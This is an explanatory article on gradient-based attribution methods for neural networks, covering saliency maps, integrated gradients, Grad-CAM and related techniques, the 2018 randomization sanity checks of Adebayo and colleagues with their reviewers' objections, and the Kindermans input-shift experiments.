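# Gradient attribution methods: the saliency sanity checks and the return in circuit tracing

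## How gradients came to be used as explanations

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network does with a particular input. These methods use derivatives to score how much each part of the input, or of the network, contributed to a chosen output. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, a picture in which the bright pixels are those that mattered for a label such as "gazelle". For a language model, the methods may score the words of a prompt or components inside the model.

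Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2017, largely on image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular maps barely changed. Many readers took this as evidence against attribution methods in general. From 2023, gradients became central again as a fast way to find the internal parts of a language model that produce a behaviour. How far the 2018 findings apply to this newer use depends on what each method computes, and the methods differ more than their maps suggest.

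### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns other numbers. It computes them through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In the image networks of this period, that function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit's output on a given input is called its activation.

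A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution usually starts from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, whereas the logit concerns only that class.

The gradient of a score $S_c(x)$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind nearly all network training, computes such derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, while attribution holds the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect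 to the input. A single backward pass computes the derivatives for every pixel and every intermediate activation.

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model carries a vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, each weighting those positions in its own learned way. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately, through a wide row of nonlinear units. Both heads and MLP layers take the stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Backpropagation runs through all of these parts, so a method that scores pixels can, with little change, score the output of an attention head.

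### Sensitivity: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad

Simonyan and colleagues began with a case where the answer is plain. If the score is linear, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that linear function are the gradient at $x_0$. The saliency map is then

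$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

with the largest of the three colour values standing for each pixel of a colour image. A bright pixel is one that needs to change least in order to move the score most.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature. It is exact for small enough changes but can mislead about large ones. Where the function has flattened out, which is called saturation, the gradient may be close to zero even though removing the feature would change the output a great deal.

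Raw gradient maps also tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates over distances too small to mean anything. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that a person could not tell apart. The values swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. Their remedy averages the map over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

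$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad produced the clearest maps when the noise was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies brought little visible improvement. The method still measures sensitivity, but averages it over a neighbourhood of the image.

### Contribution: gradient times input and integrated gradients

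The score can be sensitive to an input that contributed little to it. In a linear model, the natural measure of an input's contribution is its value times its weight, $x_i w_i$. Gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, applies the same idea to a network. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual image stays constant as the input goes to zero, which is not true in a saturated network.

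Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the assumption by measuring the slope along the way. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

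$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the error within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed up to 1,000.

The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

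$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a path, and it holds for ReLU networks even though they are not differentiable everywhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to a score's magnitude and sign. A score of 0.2 is 0.2 units of output, whereas a gradient of 0.2 is a rate, in units of output per unit of input, and a list of rates has no particular total. The difference matters when someone wants to divide a prediction among its inputs. For one molecule that a chemistry model classed as active, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

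A small example shows how sensitivity and contribution can differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, and let the input be $(1, 10)$, where $f = 8$.

| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.5 | no fixed meaning |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0), where $f = 1$ | 2 | 5 | 7 = 8 − 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 8), where $f = 5$ | 2 | 1 | 3 = 8 − 5 |

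The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector $w$ at every point, so the integral also equals $w$ and integrated gradients give $(x - x')$ times $w$, input by input. When the baseline $x'$ is zero, this is gradient times input. The model is four times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributed more because it is ten units away from zero. Version 2 of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly has an extra factor of one half in the linear result. With that factor, the scores in the middle row would add up to 3.5, which would violate completeness.

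Completeness leaves open how to divide the total, because any smooth path from baseline to input yields scores that add up correctly, and different paths can yield different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averages over several paths can do so too. The Shapley value from game theory, for example, averages over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the straight line, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other seemed somewhat subjective.

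"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions, however much their internal structure differs. The ordinary gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all have this property.

### The choice of baseline

In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 8) reverses the ranking of the two inputs, even though the model and the input values stay the same. Both rows of scores are correct, because a contribution is always relative to a baseline. One row compares the output with its value when both inputs are zero, and the other compares it with its value when $x_2$ is already large.

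For images, the usual baseline is solid black. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. They also wanted it to contain no signal. An attacker can perturb a photograph of a microscope until its elephant score is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the explanation of an elephant. Random noise meets both conditions as well as black does, but one advantage they gave for black is that it may produce cleaner pictures of edges.

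A black baseline also prevents black pixels from ever receiving a score, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for them. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out the same problem with multiplying gradients by the image. If a classifier correctly finds a black ball on a white background, the ball will never be highlighted.

Text has no obvious baseline equivalent to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word, with a vector of zeros. No real sentence has such embeddings, but training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is a reasonable limit. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists other candidates, including the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image, and argues that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. It is reasonable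 to expect anyone who reports an attribution to report the baseline too.

### Changed backward passes and Grad-CAM

Several methods in use by 2018 altered backpropagation itself. An early one was the deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which runs from a unit back down to the image to show what excites the unit. Simonyan and colleagues worked out that it is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the deconvnet's ReLU rule with the ordinary one and named the result guided backpropagation. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from above on the way back. The rules, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets side by side, are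 these:

| Method | Signal that continues downwards |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

Guided backpropagation blocks every negative signal to leave only what raises the chosen unit's activation. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. It does not measure a rate of change, and it is not guaranteed to measure how much each input contributes to the output, so tests are needed to show whether it explains the network.

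Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also has its own backward rule, but with a definite target. The output score counts as the relevance of the output unit. Each unit $k$ then shares its relevance $R_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

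$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$. The relevance of $i$ is the sum of the shares it receives. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$ rather than to a difference from a baseline. For a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues suggest splitting the bias evenly, which in the example above gives 2.5 and 5.5, a sum of 8. They defined LRP by constraints that many rules can meet. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the simplest rule reduces to gradient times input when the activations are piecewise linear and the denominators include the bias terms. Their own method, DeepLIFT, brings back a baseline by comparing each unit's activation with its value on a reference input. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*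 (2017), a later account of the method, the user chooses that reference to suit the problem.

Grad-CAM leaves the derivative alone and stops it early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient only as far as the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^k$ are grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. They averaged the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, and used the weights to add up the grids:

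$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's final ReLU keeps only the regions that contribute positively to the class score. The resulting map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the standard networks of the time. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying this map by a guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM's formula resembles gradient times input, but uses internal activations instead of pixels.

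### Why good-looking pictures counted as evidence

Nobody knew which pixels a network really used. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this and followed earlier work in judging maps by eye. They looked at whether the highlights fell on the object, and whether the map for "monkey" differed from the map for "spoon" in an image that contained both. The argument for guided backpropagation was that it produced sharper images than earlier methods. Bach and colleagues offered their heatmaps to human experts, who could check intuitively whether a classification was valid.

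The numerical tests of attribution methods had defects. One test alters the top-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls, but the score may fall because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution lands inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but a network may legitimately use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the altered data. They therefore turned to axioms, but still presented their maps as better at reflecting the distinctive features of an image.

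Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for images with two objects and asked which object each map depicted. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation made more attractive pictures than the deconvnet, but workers identified the object less often from them, which should have made users of sharp pictures cautious. Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of images and compared the drop in score with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which is a clear difference, though both values are low.

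The best evidence of the period came from the few cases in which a map pointed to a fault that researchers could confirm or rule out by other means. Grad-CAM maps suggested that a classifier distinguished doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle. Selvaraju and colleagues found that 78% of the doctors in their training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they rebalanced the set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Integrated gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours in a molecule, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network.

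Judging maps by eye had no such safeguard. Smilkov and colleagues noted that taking absolute values, or capping the brightest one per cent of pixels, could change the overall impression a map gave. They also acknowledged that the speckled raw gradient might accurately reflect how the network classifies, in which case a smoother map would be more persuasive but less accurate. They further observed that multiplying the gradient by the input can add an edge from the photograph to the map even when the gradients contain no edge. A viewer cannot tell from the finished map whether the edge came from the network or the photograph.

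## The 2018 randomization tests

To find out whether an edge in a saliency map comes from the network or from the photograph, Adebayo and colleagues kept the photograph and changed the network in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the label test, they trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Each time, they recomputed the map for the same photograph and measured how closely it resembled the original map. They took the idea from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real result with one from data that has been randomized to break the relationship under study.

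Both tests rely only on the assumption that two very different networks should receive different explanations. Researchers can run them without knowing which pixels the network really uses, knowledge that earlier evaluations lacked.

### The parameter test

A network's weights store what it learns in training, so a saliency map meant to help debug the network has to depend on them. In a linear model, the gradient is equal to the weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The parameter test checks whether this also holds for deep networks and other attribution methods.

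In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues gave random weights to the top layer, which computes the class scores, and recomputed the maps. Then they randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. The class scores become arbitrary at the first step, although every lower layer still computes the features it learned. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. This shows more directly which layers a map depends on.

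The largest network in the cascade was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It ranks the correct label among its top five classes for 93.9% of test images. Its layers form blocks of parallel filters, and the cascade replaced the filter weights, biases and normalization variables of 17 blocks in turn. The other two networks, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, were much smaller. Both classified the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small grey pictures of clothes in Fashion MNIST. The convolutional network classified 99.2% of the digits correctly, and the perceptron 98.7%. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

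### The label test

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 8 and the next 0. A large enough network can still memorize such labels, and the researchers trained each network until it was more than 95% accurate on its training set. On new images it did no better than guessing, because the labels it had learned were unrelated to the images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network with the same architecture trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on the small networks.

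"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives a medical example. If someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, retrained the model and got the same explanations as before, those explanations could not have reflected the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

The argument for the label test is weaker than the one for the parameter test, because a network trained on shuffled labels has still learned something. The third NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues raised this point. The features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image, so a faithful map could look similar whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see a difference, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the test after the researchers replied.

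### How the researchers compared two maps

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 and displayed it in two ways. The absolute-value display shows the size of each pixel's score without its sign, while the diverging display uses different colours for positive and negative scores. Scaling discards some information, such as the sum of the integrated gradients scores. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that viewers do not perceive such properties in a picture.

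They measured similarity with four numbers:

- Signed rank correlation (Spearman's) sorts the pixels by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Absolute rank correlation does the same after removing the signs, so a pixel that counted strongly against the class ranks next to one that counted strongly for it.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window, for local brightness, contrast and pattern.
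- The HOG measure, short for histogram of oriented gradients, records how much edge of each orientation lies in each cell of a picture and correlates the two records. The gradients in its name are changes of brightness across the picture and have nothing to do with backpropagation.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used the similarity measures SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs. To find the score expected by chance, it compared real saliency maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

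An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), computed rank correlations using only absolute values, over 200 images per dataset. It made a broader claim than the later NeurIPS paper, stating that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Even the plain gradient seemed affected, since its correlation fell at first and then held up through heavy randomization. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected that removing the signs had created much of the similarity. The NeurIPS paper reported the correlation with and without signs, and the result for integrated gradients depended on which was used.

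### What happened to each method

The plain gradient passed both tests because its map changed when either the weights or the labels were randomized. SmoothGrad's map also changed in the label test.

Grad-CAM also passed, according to Adebayo and colleagues. Its maps changed when the weights were randomized, and the highlighted regions became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. But on SSIM, one of the four measures, Grad-CAM's scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range throughout the cascade, as did those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and blank over large areas, so many of the windows that SSIM compares match whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues did not discuss the discrepancy, so whether Grad-CAM passed depends somewhat on which measure a reader trusts.

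Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test. Across all architectures and datasets, its maps showed no change however much of the network was random, and randomizing single layers left them almost unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an Inception v4 model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They computed the guided backpropagation map for the trained network, replaced every weight with a random one and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, even though the second network retained nothing from training.

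Other experiments reproduced this failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the maps stay identical when the last layer is randomized. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the cascade on another ImageNet classifier, VGG-16, and concluded more narrowly that guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers. That claim is better supported than independence from the model, because a map could be unaffected by the top layers of a network and still reflect the filters at the bottom.

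The label test gave weaker evidence against guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps changed when the network was trained on random labels, but objected that they still looked plausible, with positive scores across most of a test digit. The paper's abstract describes some methods as independent of both the model and the process that generated the data, which is a stronger claim than this observation supports.

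Guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map, failed along with guided backpropagation. This result is harder to accept because the Grad-CAM map changed with the weights, so the product should have changed too, at least where Grad-CAM gives a region no weight. The first reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submission looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. In one example, a corner to which Grad-CAM gave zero weight was still lit up in the product. The reviewer suspected an error, and the published reviews do not record an answer. An error here would undermine the evidence against Guided Grad-CAM, but not the evidence against guided backpropagation.

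Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco (a small songbird), the bird's shape remained visible in both methods' maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of Inception v3. Absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On this measure, the curves for both methods coincide with the plain gradient's on Inception v3, so integrated gradients responded to the weights as much as the plain gradient, which passed. In the label test, many signs likewise reversed while the outline of the digit stayed intact.

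The researchers did not classify these two methods as passing or failing. They described a mismatch between how the maps look and how the pixels rank, and warned that an analyst who relied on visual inspection could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

### Why the photograph shows through

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the photograph, and integrated gradients multiplies an average of gradients by the photograph minus the baseline. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, while gradient times input is a noisy copy of the photograph.

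To see how strong the effect is, Adebayo and colleagues ran a test without a network. They took an ImageNet image $x$, drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$ to stand for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and compared the product of $x$ and $u$ with the product of $x$ and $v$, pixel by pixel. The products remained similar even when the random vectors differed drastically. The researchers concluded that a method that multiplies the input by the gradient may mostly return the input when the gradient looks like noise, as it tends to.

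A short calculation shows why the signs matter so much. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent and average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i u_i)(x_i v_i)\big] = x_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_i]\,\mathbb{E}[v_i] = 0,$$

so the signed scores of the two maps are uncorrelated. Without the signs, the expectation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|x_i u_i|\,|x_i v_i|\big] = x_i^2\,\mathbb{E}|u_i|\,\mathbb{E}|v_i|,$$

which is large wherever $x_i$ is large. Both maps are then strong at the same pixels, for a reason that has nothing to do with either network.

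Black backgrounds make the effect extreme. Sundararajan and Taly put the share of black pixels in a typical MNIST digit at nearly 80%. With a black baseline, these pixels all score zero in every map. Suppose the remaining 20% receive unrelated scores from two networks. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, the black pixels tie for the bottom places in both maps and the digit fills the top fifth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the black pixels all have rank 0.4 and the digit's pixels average 0.9, so the ranks have a covariance of 0.0400, a variance of 0.0407 and a correlation of 0.98. When the same scores are ranked with their signs, the black pixels tie in the middle, the digit's pixels scatter at random to either end, and the correlation is zero.

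Noise was therefore the wrong baseline for these methods, because two maps multiplied by the same photograph will have an absolute rank correlation far above zero even if they come from unrelated networks.

The third reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the main reason to avoid multiplying by the input was that it gives zero a special status, and that the persistence of the photograph in the attribution map was a side effect. On MNIST, zero means no ink, so it is reasonable for a zero pixel to contribute nothing. In a natural photograph, zero means black, and the reviewer saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white.

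### Why an untrained network can draw edges

The second explanation that Adebayo and colleagues offered concerns architecture. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, which makes its features informative even before training. Researchers had already used untrained networks as a source of features for classifiers, and had trained networks on a single image to remove noise or fill in missing parts. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cited a result in which features from a randomly initialized convolutional network were enough to classify MNIST digits with an error of 2%. A saliency map could therefore pick up real structure in an image even when the network's weights are random.

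Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for the simplest possible case, a network with one convolutional filter. The filter has nine weights $w_{kl}$, with $k$ and $l$ running from −1 to 1. At each position the network computes a weighted sum of a pixel and its neighbours, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results over the whole image:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j}\max(0, z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\,x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

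The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative. Let $a_{ij}$ be that derivative, so that $a_{ij} = 1$ means that the unit at position $(i,j)$ is on. Away from the border, the pixel $x_{ij}$ enters nine of the sums, namely $z_{i+k,\,j+l}$, and it enters each with the weight $w_{kl}$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

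The pixel values affect the gradient only by determining which units are on. Nine units, each on or off, allow $2^9 = 512$ patterns, so for a given filter the gradient at a pixel can take at most 512 values. In a region of uniform brightness, all nine sums are equal, so the units are either all on or all off and the gradient is constant. Where the brightness changes, some units may switch, which changes the gradient.

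For example, suppose a one-dimensional filter has the weights $w_{-1} = -1$, $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0.5$, and a row of pixels has brightness 1 up to some point and brightness 5 after it.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum $z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Unit on? ($a$) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

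The gradient is 0.5 in both the dark and bright regions and differs only at the pixels around the step, even though the filter was never trained. Another set of random weights would produce different numbers, but any departure from the constant would still appear at the step, because that is where the photograph changes.

The derivation predicts no edge if all the weights are positive, because every unit then stays on across the step and the gradient is the same everywhere. It also covers only the plain gradient, which passed the tests on deep networks, so explaining why guided backpropagation failed requires analyzing that method's altered rules. For networks with many layers, Adebayo and colleagues wrote only that a similar principle might apply.

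Two reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues were not convinced by its analysis of the convolutional layer. The first called it "rather hand wavy". The third pointed out that a single convolution followed by pooling is a kind of edge detector, so a map that shows edges may correctly explain this network. This objection is sound. The derivation explains where edges in a map can come from, but it does not show that the map is wrong.

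### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, so its output cannot explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with saliency maps of Inception v3 and found that some looked strikingly similar. By SSIM, the most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed under randomization. The researchers also removed everything from a photograph except its edges, and the guided backpropagation maps of the full photograph and of its edges looked alike.

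"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that some saliency methods may in effect perform unsupervised image processing. It also warned that this can mislead viewers. A picture of a bird's edges marks the bird, which is where a sensible classifier should look, so a person who expects the classifier to be sensible will take the picture as confirmation.

The second reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues replied that the maps' similarity to an edge detector's output was not surprising, since networks do process edges and shapes, and asked for a measurement of how well a map's strong pixels match the edges in the image. The first reviewer found the two only somewhat similar and noted that the differences might reflect the model. Resemblance to an edge detector is weak evidence against a method on its own, because an accurate map of a network that relied on edges would also show edges. The comparison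 is persuasive for guided backpropagation because the parameter test shows that its map stays the same after the network's learned weights are randomized.

### What an invariance rules out

An explanation method is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues argued that every method has some invariances, and that a method should be rejected when one of them conflicts with the task. For example, suppose a method $E$ gives the same explanation on input $x$ for a trained network $f$ and a random network $g$, so that $E(f, x) = E(g, x)$. Someone who judges by the explanation alone must then give the same answer for both networks when asked, for instance, whether the network has learned to recognize birds. If the correct answers differ, that person will be wrong about at least one of the networks.

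Adebayo and colleagues ruled out using a failing method to debug a model, find outliers in its data or explain the relationship it learned between inputs and outputs. They did not rule out other uses. A method that ignores the weights may still depend on the architecture, and could serve a task that only requires knowledge of the architecture. The first reviewer of the paper had asked for this distinction, suggesting that it claim independence from "model parameters" rather than "properties of the model".

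Strictly, the argument applies only to identical explanations, but it extends to those whose differences the user cannot perceive. This extension hardly matters for guided backpropagation, whose maps were nearly the same by every standard, but it matters a great deal for integrated gradients. A viewer who sees only the absolute-value picture may be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. A program that reads the signed scores could detect the change, because their order bears almost no relation to the original after the top layers are randomized. The tests are therefore clearer evidence against displaying integrated gradients as absolute values than against the scores themselves.

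Passing the two checks is weak evidence that a method explains a network. A method that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and coloured the pixels from its output would produce a new map for every network but explain none of them. The plain gradient also passes, yet it can mislead under saturation. Sarpong and Commey write that the checks are necessary but not sufficient, and that a method can pass both without giving users anything that helps with their task. The first reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper made the same point in 2018 and added that optimizing methods to pass the checks would not advance the field much.

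### How readers and authors understood the result

The reviewers largely accepted the principle but debated the evidence. The first gave the paper a 7 for its novelty and likely influence, but would not have argued strongly against rejection. The second rated it marginally below acceptance because it relied on judging images by eye where quantitative measures were easy to obtain, and because it did not explain its findings well enough. The third raised the score to 8 after the researchers added more methods and some ImageNet results. NeurIPS accepted the paper and made it a spotlight, according to the publication page of Adebayo and colleagues.

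The first review's summary also left out the middle category. It grouped integrated gradients with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose explanations look very similar whether or not the weights are random. The pictures do look similar, but the summary omits the signed ranks, on which integrated gradients and the plain gradient were indistinguishable in the published Inception v3 results.

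The third reviewer asked which methods the researchers would recommend. The published paper lists the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. The tests support rejecting methods that fail but not recommending those that pass, though readers could easily take the list as a recommendation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks may have produced some of the negative results.

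All the experiments used networks that take an image as input, and nearly all the methods tested were variants of the gradient or of its product with the input. Adebayo and colleagues considered their methodology general enough for any explanation approach, and called for tests of many other invariances. They described the failing methods as "incapable" of supporting tasks that require faithfulness to the model or the data, but hoped the paper would lead to stricter evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

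## Other evidence against saliency maps, and how far the verdict spread

The randomization tests changed a network and checked whether its saliency map changed too. Two papers from late 2017 had already looked for the opposite fault, a map that changes while the network's behaviour stays the same. Later studies examined whether the highlighted pixels hold useful information and whether people can use a map to find a model's faults. Researchers then proved limits on what some attributions can reveal.

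### A shift that the network cancels

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared saliency maps from two equivalent networks that took differently encoded images. The first network classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. If the shift is $m$, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$ gets the new bias $b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$. All activations, gradients and predictions stay the same, so any difference between the two maps comes from the encoding.

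The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which had been shifted. The integrated gradients maps agreed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved with the shift, but differed when the baseline was zero, which means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

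The earlier linear example, $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$ at the input $(1, 10)$, shows the same thing. Suppose someone records $x_2 - 10$ instead of $x_2$. The input becomes $(1, 0)$, the constant rises from 1 to 6, and the output is still 8.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 2 and 5 | 2 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | 2 and 5 | 2 and 0 |
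| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data to (0, −10) | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |

The last row holds for any constant shift, since $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$ and the gradients along the path are unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues also constructed shifts that made both of their baselines fail. They used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, faint enough to leave the digit visible, and the cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. A uniformly black image is no longer the same baseline after this shift, because the encoding of "black" now contains the cat. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledged that normalizing the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but objected that this handles only one case at a time.

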